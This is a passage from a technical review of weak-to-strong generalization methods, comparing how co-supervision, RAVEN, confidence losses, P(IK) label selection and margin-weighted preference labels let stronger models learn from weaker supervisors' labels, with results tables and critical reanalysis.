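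The supervisors were AlexNet models, and the student used DINOv2, a later version of DINO. When the right specialist was chosen for every image, each doubling of the number of supervisors raised their collective accuracy by more than five points. When the student chose the specialists, the increase was about two thirds as large. Using eight specialists and the filter raised PGR by more than 15 percentage points compared with using one generalist, and the filter helped in every configuration tested. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, paintings and other kinds of image, six specialists and the filter raised PGR by 17 points with single-class labels and 14 points with probabilities.

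Liu and Alahi report the students' results only as PGR. If the supervisor were 30 points below the ceiling, for example, a 15-point gain in PGR would be a gain of 4.5 points in accuracy. Jeon and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with seven supervisors and reached 68.6% accuracy, 1.8 points higher than with one supervisor's labels. The auxiliary confidence loss, which also relies on the student's predictions, reached 68.3% with one supervisor. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using the student's predictions rather than from adding supervisors.

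### Learning how much to trust each supervisor

Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, learns one weight for each supervisor and uses it for the whole dataset. Choosing the right supervisors matters more under distribution shift, because supervisors that perform equally well on familiar data can perform very differently on unfamiliar data.

RAVEN first trains the student only on items on which all supervisors agree, with equal weights for all supervisors. It then trains on every item, using the weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as the label. Each step adjusts both the student and the weights to bring the student's predictions closer to that average, so supervisors whose predictions are closer to the student's gain weight. The method needs no true labels, but it works only if the student's early predictions, which it learns from the supervisors' consensus, are closest to those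 of the best supervisor. If most supervisors make the same mistake, the method may give them more weight.

The table compares versions of the method on the three shifted image datasets. Figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 46.8 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 46.8 |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 49.6 | 72.2 | 27.5 | 49.8 |
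| Learned weights from the start | 52.1 | 72.3 | 29.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned weights after unanimous labels (RAVEN) | 52.8 | 73.7 | 29.5 | 52.0 |
| Separate learned weights for each image | 49.3 | 73.5 | 27.6 | 50.1 |
| Best supervisor, chosen with true labels | 53.2 | 73.2 | 28.6 | 51.7 |
| True labels | 94.8 | 97.9 | 59.7 | 84.1 |

RAVEN's advertised 55% improvement on images is a relative gain in average PGR, which rose from 10.4% with equal weights to 16.1% with RAVEN. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points. RAVEN's scores varied by about three or four points between runs, so the result on any one dataset is uncertain. The student also remained 32 points below the ceiling.

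Most of the gain over equal weights came from learning the weights, while starting with unanimous labels added only about half a point. Separate weights for each image did worse than RAVEN's, even though they are in principle more flexible and could all take the same values. Jeon and colleagues suggest that they are harder to optimise. One image provides very little evidence for setting its own weights, while RAVEN can use the whole dataset to learn a single weight for each supervisor.

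RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate supervisor. It always did so on FMoW, but sometimes missed on iWildCam and Camelyon17. It tended to miss when the supervisors' accuracies were further apart, which is when the choice mattered more. On iWildCam, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 9.8 points when RAVEN missed and 7.1 when it chose correctly. On Camelyon17, it was 6.9 and 3.4.

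#### Results on text

In their text experiments, Jeon and colleagues tested product reviews by new reviewers and medical exam questions from another country. Three equally weighted supervisors were slightly worse than one in all five comparisons. The review supervisors were separately fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, so they may have shared most of their errors.

RAVEN beat training on one supervisor's labels in all five classification tests, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. On preferences between chatbot responses, its win rate was 1.3 to 2.3 points higher than when the supervisors were weighted equally. The two largest classification gains, both on reviews, are hard to attribute to finding a better supervisor. The supervisors' accuracy in those tests varied by less than 0.1 points between runs, so they were probably about equally accurate. Starting with unanimous labels may have helped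 more here than it did on images, but Jeon and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately only on images.

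## Can the student's own beliefs show which labels to distrust?

The student is the more capable model, so when it disagrees with a weak label, the label may well be wrong. Co-supervised learning and RAVEN use the student's predictions to choose among several supervisors. With only one supervisor, a method can weigh the student's prediction against each weak label directly. The best-known way to do this, the auxiliary confidence loss, produced large gains in OpenAI's 2023 experiments, but later tests with smaller models had mixed results.

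### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

Burns and colleagues point out that the auxiliary confidence loss is the same as ordinary cross-entropy with a target that combines the weak label and the student's own answer:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer, unlike the weak label, is hardened, meaning it counts as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no" however sure the student is. OpenAI raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

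Suppose the weak label is "30% yes" and the student predicts "90% yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would pull the student from 90% towards 30%, while the confidence loss pulls it towards 82.5%. The initial gradient is an eighth as large with the confidence loss, because it is proportional to the distance from the target.

If the student had predicted only "60% yes", its hardened answer would still be 1 and the target would still be 82.5%. Training would then push the student further from the weak label, even though the student's prediction was barely more than a guess.

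The loss is an implicit reliability estimate because it treats a weak label as less trustworthy when the student disagrees with it. It doesn't score individual labels, so it has no AUC or purity, and we can judge it only by how well the students trained with it perform.

Once α exceeds 0.5, the target is always on the student's side of 50%, even if the supervisor gives the opposite answer a probability of 100%. For the largest students, α passed 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, which was about a quarter of the way through the first of two passes over the data. For most items, the weak label could therefore never directly override the student's answer, though it could still influence the student's answers to other items.

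#### Why the classes need to be balanced

OpenAI set the cut-off between "yes" and "no" separately for each batch of 32 items, rather than fixing it at 50%, so that exactly half of the student's answers became "yes". This stops a student that leans towards "no" from labelling almost everything "no" and then training on those answers.

The rule works because OpenAI had balanced its datasets. If only 4 of the 32 correct answers were "yes", the rule would still produce 16 "yes" answers, and at least 12 of them would be wrong. Burns and colleagues say that for unbalanced data, the share of each class should come from the supervisor's predictions, and that the method is practical only when there are few classes. Balancing the answers this way had little effect in most of their experiments but helped significantly in a few.

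### What happened in OpenAI's experiments

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4, trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the loss was slightly worse than ordinary training. It also did not help on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

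Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so the GPT-4 result is unlikely to come from tuning on the test. However, they used a larger α for the largest students, which makes those students harder to compare with the smaller ones.

The loss also led students to copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. It reduced agreement mainly on items the supervisor got wrong, as a useful reliability signal should. In a few of the most successful cases, the student was correct more often than it agreed with its supervisor.

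Early stopping provides further evidence. A student that is learning its supervisor's errors can become less accurate as training continues, so it helps to stop at the right moment. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, choosing that moment with true labels instead of weak labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss had apparently already prevented much of the decline in accuracy.

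Only the large students benefited, likely in part because their own beliefs were better. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues also tested models with only a prompt and no fine-tuning. Most did poorly, but the largest, given five worked examples, were competitive with fine-tuned models on many tasks. A small student has much less knowledge with which to judge a weak label.

#### The weaker variants

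OpenAI tried several other losses, mostly in preliminary experiments:

- The product loss multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. It consistently beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss.
- The entropy loss rewards the student for moving away from 50% in either direction, and a similar loss uses the squared distance from 50%. Both helped when OpenAI trained only a linear classifier on the student's features, but they were generally worse than the main loss when it fine-tuned the whole model. They did badly on unbalanced classes.
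- Generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, was no better than ordinary cross-entropy.

The product loss takes account of how confident both models are. In the earlier example, a student at 90% and a weak label of 30% give a target of 79%. If the student is at only 60%, the target drops to 39%, because the weak supervisor is then the more confident of the two. The loss also needs no balancing within a batch, and Burns and colleagues suggest that it might be adapted to tasks where the student writes an answer.

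*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) set α to only 0.2 because the main loss can be unstable within a small batch. The loss slightly improved results for GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless responses.

### Images and video

OpenAI's ImageNet experiment is a baseline without a confidence loss. AlexNet labelled 40,000 images, and the students were linear classifiers trained on the features of two DINO models, which had learned from images without class labels.

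| Student | AlexNet | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The second student had the lower PGR but gained nearly twice as many accuracy points. When Jeon and colleagues added the confidence loss to a similar experiment with DINO ViT-B/8, PGR rose from about 61% to 68%.

#### An adaptive weight

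The auxiliary confidence loss uses the same α for every image. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight that depends on the image. They wanted the student to rely on its own answer when it was confident and on the supervisor otherwise. In place of α, their formula uses

β = exp(CE(student, own answer)) / [exp(CE(student, own answer)) + exp(CE(student, supervisor's answer))]

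Both answers are hardened here, so each cross-entropy is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to that class. The formula therefore simplifies to

β = p(supervisor's class) / [p(supervisor's class) + p(student's top class)]

where both probabilities are the student's.

The printed formula does the opposite of what Guo and colleagues intended. If the student gives 90% to its own answer and 2% to the supervisor's, β is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.02, and the student trains almost entirely on the weak label. If it gives them 40% and 35%, β is 0.47. The weight reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the models agree. Reversing the signs of the cross-entropies would give the intended behaviour, so the printed formula may contain a mistake that the code does not.

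The table shows the experiments that trained students only on the supervisor's predictions. Most of the paper's experiments also used true labels. "Ordinary" means standard distillation, in which the student imitates the supervisor's probabilities. CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Supervisor and student | Dataset | Ordinary | Fixed α | Adaptive |
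|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 and ResNet32×4 | CIFAR-100 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 and WRN-40-2 | CIFAR-100 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 and VGG13 | CIFAR-100 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 and ResNet32×4 | CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| ResNet50 and ViT-B | ImageNet | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| ResNet50 and ViT-B | iNaturalist | 71.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

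The paper's reported gains of 2 to 8 points for these students are relative to the supervisor's accuracy, and ordinary distillation achieves most of them. The adaptive loss was the best method every time, beating ordinary distillation by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but making the weight adaptive added only 0.1 to 0.4 points over the fixed version.

The order was reversed in Jeon and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where the adaptive loss reached 67.9% and the fixed version 68.3%. Neither loss clearly helped on their three datasets with distribution shift. The fixed version gained about a point on iWildCam and Camelyon17 and lost about a point on FMoW, while the adaptive version gained a point on iWildCam and made almost no difference on the other two.

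#### Judging video quality

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, trained a large multimodal model to judge how good videos look. Its weak labels came from five existing quality models and from artificially degraded videos, where the less degraded version should look better.

Their "confidence loss" is an entropy loss. It rewards any confident prediction and doesn't use the student's hardened answer. Its weight changes during training and, by the printed formula, becomes tiny when the student confidently contradicts the label, much as in *Vision Superalignment*.

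Cao and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, which isolated the effect of this loss. It made no real difference on familiar kinds of video, where the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.858 without it and 0.857 with it. They report clear gains on unfamiliar kinds, such as gaming videos and videos with unusual frame rates. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the entropy term from that of its changing weight, and the result provides little evidence about OpenAI's version of the loss.

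### Later tests on text

EleutherAI's replication found that OpenAI's loss usually helped, but not convincingly. In Jeon and colleagues' text experiments, the loss lowered accuracy in six of seven classification comparisons, by up to 0.6 points, and the adaptive version lowered it in all seven, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. These tasks had more than two classes, so OpenAI's rule of making half of the answers "yes" did not apply directly.

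In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested three of the losses with a Qwen-14B student on yes/no versions of SciQ, BoolQ (questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). The table shows the change in the student's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training on weak labels.

| Supervisor | Loss | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
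|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Auxiliary confidence | +4.3 | −3.7 | +1.4 |
| | Product | +3.7 | −4.9 | +1.4 |
| | Adaptive | −3.9 | −3.1 | −4.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Auxiliary confidence | +1.4 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| | Product | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| | Adaptive | +1.5 | +0.9 | −1.2 |

The auxiliary confidence loss helped in four of the six comparisons. The product loss did about as well, which suggests OpenAI may have dismissed it too early. The adaptive loss hurt in four of the six, so its small but consistent gains on images did not carry over to text.

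### Predicting whether the student knows the answer

A hardened answer counts the same whether the student knows the answer or is guessing. Lang and colleagues' own method tries to tell these cases apart. It trains a classifier to estimate P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", an idea that comes from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues:

1. The student answers questions from another dataset, usually ARC, whose true answers are available. Each question gets the label "know" if the student was right and "don't know" if it was wrong.
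2. The student, with an extra output added, learns to predict this label from the question.
3. On the target dataset, if P(IK) is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the weak label.
4. Otherwise, the student trains on the weak label after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.

The adjustment is called graph smoothing:

smoothed label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels in the batch

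Questions count for more in the average if the student's internal representations of them are more similar to that of the question being smoothed. The neighbours' labels may be weak labels or the student's own. These labels contribute only a tenth of the result, so smoothing can reverse a weak label only if it started between about 44% and 56%. For example, a weak label of "20% yes" can rise to 28% at most.

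P(IK) estimates whether the student knows the answer to a question, not whether the weak label is correct. If the student knows the answer and the weak label is also right, replacing the label changes little. The method can therefore work without identifying wrong labels, as long as the student's replacements are right more often than the labels they replace. Lang and colleagues do not report how often the replacements were right.

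#### What each part contributed

The full method beat ordinary training and the rival losses on all three datasets, with both supervisors. Lang and colleagues then removed parts of it, using Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on weak labels | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Smoothing without the classifier | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
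| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Classifier used to choose labels, without smoothing | 90.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| True labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Lang and colleagues conclude that the classifier contributed most, because removing it lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while removing smoothing lowered it by only 0.3 to 0.7. But removing the classifier also removes the student's extra training on true labels from ARC.

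The third row of the table controls for the effect of the extra training. Its student had that training but used every weak label unchanged. The extra training alone produced three quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and about a third on CosmosQA. Using the classifier to choose labels added between a quarter of a point and 0.9 points. The table has no error bars, so the smallest of these differences could be noise.

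The selection probably helps, since it improved on the control for all three datasets, but its effect is much smaller than the headline results suggest. The rival losses were also at a disadvantage because they had no access to ARC's true labels.

#### How well the classifier transfers

This method needs true labels from another task, as do the hidden-state predictors that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on the supervisor. Both are useful only if they transfer to the task without true labels. The AUCs below measure how well P(IK) separates questions the student answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Winogrande tests commonsense reasoning about what a word refers to.

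| Questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The classifier trained on ARC transferred well to SciQ, which also consists of science questions, and fairly well to the two reading tasks. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, it did slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues describe the overall results as decent generalization, which is fair for the first three datasets but not for GSM8K.

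The classifier's training data mattered less for the student's final accuracy. When the classifier was trained on CosmosQA or Winogrande instead of ARC, the student still beat ordinary training by about two points or more on BoolQ and by at least 1.7 on SciQ. But extra training on true labels helps by itself, so these gains don't show that all three classifiers were good at choosing labels.

### When the student is confidently wrong

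All these methods risk reinforcing the student's own mistakes. If the student wrongly answers "yes" and the weak label is correctly "no", the confidence loss reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct one. Each further pass over the data can then make the student more certain of the wrong answer.

The student's beliefs are also not fully independent of the supervisor, because they change during training. After learning an error from some weak labels, the student can repeat it as its "own" answer to later items. In the ImageNet experiment, the student's classifier learns everything it knows about the classes from AlexNet's labels. The student does have better features, which may make the supervisor's errors harder to fit than the correct pattern.

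The harm was clearest on BoolQ. GPT-2, the supervisor, answered 64.9% of the test questions correctly, and the student reached 65.9% with ordinary training. The student scored below its supervisor with all three other losses, reaching 62.2% with the auxiliary confidence loss, 61.0% with the product loss and 62.8% with the adaptive loss. It reached 89.9% when trained on true labels.

The quality of the weak labels can't explain this on its own. GPT-2 was about as accurate on SciQ (64.7%) as on BoolQ, yet the confidence loss helped a lot on SciQ. Ordinary training had already taken the student 13 points above its supervisor on SciQ, but only one point above it on BoolQ. On CosmosQA, the student led by 5 points, and the confidence loss had an effect between the other two. This suggests that the loss amplifies whatever the student is already learning, so it helps a student that is moving beyond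 its supervisor and hurts one that is mostly copying it. Three datasets are too few to establish that, and the pattern is less clear with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor.

Jeon and colleagues saw a related risk in RAVEN. If the supervisors' weights can change while the student is still inaccurate, the student can reduce its loss by giving more weight to supervisors that agree with its early predictions. Keeping the weights equal during the initial training on unanimous labels raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 52.0%. This fits their explanation, but the gain is small relative to the variation between runs.

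There is also evidence that the student's own beliefs can help show which labels to distrust. The labels that OpenAI's students stopped copying were mainly wrong, and Burns and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that training on a model's own predictions can reduce a supervisor's bias. Increasing α gradually gives the student some time to learn the task before its own answers start to dominate.

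The student's beliefs may be less reliable on the tasks for which weak supervision is intended. Burns and colleagues warn that their language models had probably seen similar questions during pretraining, including science questions like those in SciQ. A student that has effectively seen the answers can correct weak labels unusually well. In the ImageNet experiments, which avoid this problem because DINO never saw class labels, the confidence loss added only 1.4 points.

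## What worked for preference and reward-model labels?

Chat models learn partly from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A weak label here is the supervisor's choice of the better response. The student may be a reward model, which scores each response, or a chat model that learns to write responses the supervisor prefers.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels for OpenAI's reward-modelling data. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 10% and rarely rose above 20%. Wen and colleagues' AI agents later did much better, though not in production training.

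Even the "true" human labels are unreliable, so a supervisor that contradicts one may be right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

Supervisors usually score both responses, so the natural reliability signal is the margin, the difference between the two scores. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns it into a probability:

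probability that the label is correct = sigmoid(margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

If the supervisor is well calibrated, a margin of 0 means its label has a 50% chance of being correct, a margin of 0.2 means 55%, and a margin of 2 means 88%.

### Weighting labels by their margin

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, introduced Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization. A small supervisor, OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, first learns from human labels on 30% of the data and then labels the other 70%. As in Guo and Yang's frequency-based weighting, the student trains on all of these weak labels, but the method multiplies the loss for each one by

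weight = 2 × (sigmoid(margin) − 0.5)

A margin of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a margin of 0.2 gives 0.10.

The formula makes sense because it gives a label with probability p of being correct a weight of 2p − 1, which is the label's net signal under the earlier rule of thumb. Suppose that half of 1,000 labels have a margin of 2 and half have a margin of 0.2. With equal weights, they are as useful as about 185 correct labels. Keeping only the 500 with large margins raises this to 290, and weighting all 1,000 raises it to 295. Weighting is only slightly better than a well-chosen filter here, but it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. The calculation assumes that the margins are calibrated. Afzali and colleagues call their weights well calibrated but don't report a test.

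#### The filtering test

Before trying weights, Afzali and colleagues kept only the labels with the largest margins. They trained chat models as students using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows "gold reward accuracy", the percentage of comparisons in which a separate reward model scores the trained student's response above one from the same student before preference training. An accuracy of 50% means no improvement.

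| Student and data | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All weak labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmless | 72.3 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 66.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, helpful | 70.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 67.7 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | 70.6 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpful | 58.7 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 71.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

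The strictest filter beat the full set in all six rows, by 1.8 to 8.1 points, with less than a third as many labels.

The result also fits OpenAI's finding that confidence filtering helps when labels are around 60% correct, since these supervisors agreed with the human labels on 63% to 69% of pairs. By the rule of thumb, the top 30% of labels from a supervisor with 64% accuracy are more useful than the full set if over 76% of them are correct. That seems achievable, but the paper doesn't report what share of the filtered labels were correct.

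#### The weighted results

The main experiment used larger students, OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, with three datasets and three preference-training methods. Students trained on weighted labels averaged 69.1%, compared with 65.7% for unweighted weak labels and 65.8% for human labels on the same pairs. Weighting beat unweighted labels in 16 of 18 comparisons and human labels in 17. The paper's main reported gains of about 5% appear to be relative increases, not percentage points. With GPT-4 as the judge instead of a reward model, the averages were similar, at 70.6% for weighted labels, 66.0% for unweighted weak labels and 66.3% for human labels.

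However, the unweighted labels came from a supervisor trained differently, following earlier work by Tao and Li. In Afzali and colleagues' own test, supervisors trained that way agreed with human labels on 55% of pairs on average, compared with 65% for Afzali and colleagues' supervisors. Some of the 3.4-point gain therefore probably comes from better labels rather than weighting.

The same comparison suggests that gold reward accuracy is a poor indicator of whether labels are correct. On HH-RLHF, the unweighted baseline's labels matched human choices only 52% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet its students averaged 70.3% gold reward accuracy, slightly above the 69.1% for students trained on human labels. Each student also started from a version fine-tuned on responses that its own annotator preferred. If the metric compares the student with that version, a high score could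 partly reflect a poor starting point.

Comparing weighting formulas is a cleaner test because the supervisor stays the same. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the method's formula averaged 72.7%, compared with 69.4% for the plain sigmoid, which gives even a tie half weight. This suggests that suppressing near-ties helps. But the margin itself, capped at 1, averaged only 68.4%, although it also gives near-ties very little weight. Chance may explain much of that difference, since every result comes from a single training run and the paper's error estimates cover only variation between test prompts.

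#### Weighting or filtering?

Afzali and colleagues report that weighting consistently beat the best filter, averaging 72.3% against 68.5% for keeping the top 30% of labels. But the two results seem to come from different sets of experiments, because the students trained on human labels score very differently in each. The next table therefore compares each method with the human-label student reported alongside it, using the combined helpful and harmless data.

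| Student | Method | Human labels | Weak labels with the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Top 30% | 64.4 | 67.7 | +3.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | Weighting | 71.5 | 69.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Top 30% | 61.8 | 71.3 | +9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Weighting | 71.1 | 75.2 | +4.1 |

On this measure, filtering did better for both students. The paper doesn't explain why the human-label scores differ, so it's unclear which method is better. Weighting has a practical advantage because the filter's best cut-off varied between datasets.

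### Adding confident labels to a small labelled set

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested confidence thresholds with an even weaker supervisor. Their labels came from simple rules rather than a smaller language model. For example, the rules favoured responses that were longer, contained more numbers or had a more positive tone. A statistical model combined the rules to estimate the probability that one response was better.

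The researchers then added the weak labels with the highest confidence to a small set of original labels and trained a reward model on both. The table shows results for the largest and smallest sets of original labels. Scores are F1 percentages, which combine precision and recall. The original labels came from GPT-4 for both versions of UltraFeedback and from people for HH-RLHF and MT-Bench.

| Dataset | Original labels | No weak labels | All weak labels | Best threshold | Weak labels kept at best threshold |
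|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 956 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.1 | 1,051 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 4,838 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 64.7 | 476 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 968 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 2,106 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 5,726 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 692 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 1,146 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 453 |
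| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 16,622 |

Weak labels were most useful when original labels were scarce. On HH-RLHF, adding the best set of weak labels to 1,448 original labels improved the reward model by about one point, but adding any of the tested sets to 14,472 original labels made it worse.

These results are weaker evidence that confidence predicts correctness than they appear. A stricter threshold also adds fewer weak labels, so it would limit the damage from bad ones even if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Comparison with a random sample of weak labels of the same size would have separated the two effects, but Hauptvogel and colleagues report no such baseline. They also picked the best threshold after seeing the evaluation scores, which exaggerates the gains.

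The gains on UltraFeedback with averaged ratings are large enough to suggest that confident labels contain useful information. The MT-Bench results are less convincing because the test set had only 386 comparisons. Keeping 1,902 weak labels gave 77.3%, while keeping 2,416 gave 72.0%.

The confidence scores were badly calibrated on HH-RLHF. In one experiment, nearly half of the 137,484 weak labels had a confidence of at least 90%. If the scores had been accurate, at least about 70% of all the labels would have been correct, but only about 53% were. One likely cause is that the rules overlap, so the same superficial difference counts as separate evidence under several of them.

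### Grading the steps of an argument

Some reward models, called process reward models, grade each step of a written solution instead of the whole response. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained one for questions about genes, typically whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another.

Six automatic labellers judged whether each step was correct. Three were the same language model, Qwen3-32B, given different background information. The other three used smaller models to continue the solution from that step several times, and checked how often the continuations reached the true answer. The majority verdict became the weak label.

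The supervision here was "weak" only in a loose sense, because the student, Qwen3-4B, was much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter judge, and all six labellers used the true final answer. The experiment therefore tests how to use noisy step labels rather than how to supervise a stronger model.

#### The two consensus signals

The first signal, self-consensus, measures how far the labellers agree on a step:

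self-consensus = 1 − variance of the labels

Each label is 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". If all six labels agree, the score is 1. A five-to-one split gives 0.86, and a three-to-three split gives 0.75.

The second signal, neighbourhood consensus, is the average self-consensus of the 20 steps with the most similar text. In some versions, those steps must also concern biologically similar genes. The score doesn't depend on whether the similar steps received the same label, so it would be 1 even if the labellers unanimously approved ten of them and unanimously rejected the other ten.

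The method divides the steps into four groups using cut-offs on the two signals. It selects whole solutions so that the four groups are as equally represented as possible, deliberately keeping some doubtful steps. It can also leave chosen groups out of the training loss.

#### Which steps helped?

Chan and colleagues tested their reward model by using it to choose among eight answers from another language model. On a cell type absent from the training data, a reward model trained on 100,000 selected solutions reached an F1 of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for one trained on all 351,000. Selection therefore greatly reduced the amount of training data used, but a model trained on 100,000 randomly chosen solutions would have been a better baseline.

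In the ablation, Chan and colleagues trained separate reward models on each group of steps. The table shows F1 on the new cell type and on a different task, which was to link genetic variants to diseases. For the second task, they tried two measures of biological similarity, one based on cell images and one on protein sequences.

| Labellers agree on the step | Labellers agree on similar steps | New cell type | New task, cell images | New task, protein sequences |
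|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.4 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| Yes | No | 60.6 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| No | Yes | 57.5 | 86.3 | 89.5 |
| No | No | 52.4 | 85.8 | 89.5 |

Both signals helped on the new cell type, but agreement on the step itself mattered more. Steps with both kinds of consensus made up about 62% of all labels, so part of their advantage may come from having more data.

Combining groups reduced the differences between them. Adding any one of the other three groups to the steps with full consensus raised F1 to between 64.2% and 64.7%. Even adding the steps with neither kind of consensus raised it by 0.8 points, about as much as adding the steps where the labellers agreed but the neighbourhood did not.

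The ranking did not hold on the new task, protein sequences, where steps with full consensus gave the worst result of the four groups. Judging from the reported accuracies, the test had about 290 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Individual steps also had no expert labels, so we don't know how often the agreed labels were correct.

### What happened on unfamiliar preferences?

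People's preferences can differ from one dataset to the next, so a student can learn one dataset well without learning what people generally want. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training on one at a time and testing on all three in the same category. The supervisors had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

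The study compared four methods, none of which filtered labels by margin:

- Ordinary training on the supervisor's probabilities.
- The auxiliary confidence loss, which gives weight to the student's own predictions.
- SEAM, in which the strong model explains how some principles apply to the responses and the weak model then chooses between them.
- ANCHOR, the paper's own method, which penalises the student if its hidden states move too far from those of the original pretrained model.

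The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The last row is for a strong model trained on the dataset's true labels.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Confidence loss | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| SEAM | 58.4 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
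| ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| True labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The ordinary student beat its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but was only slightly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The confidence loss and SEAM did worse than the ordinary student on HelpSteer3, the familiar dataset, but better elsewhere.

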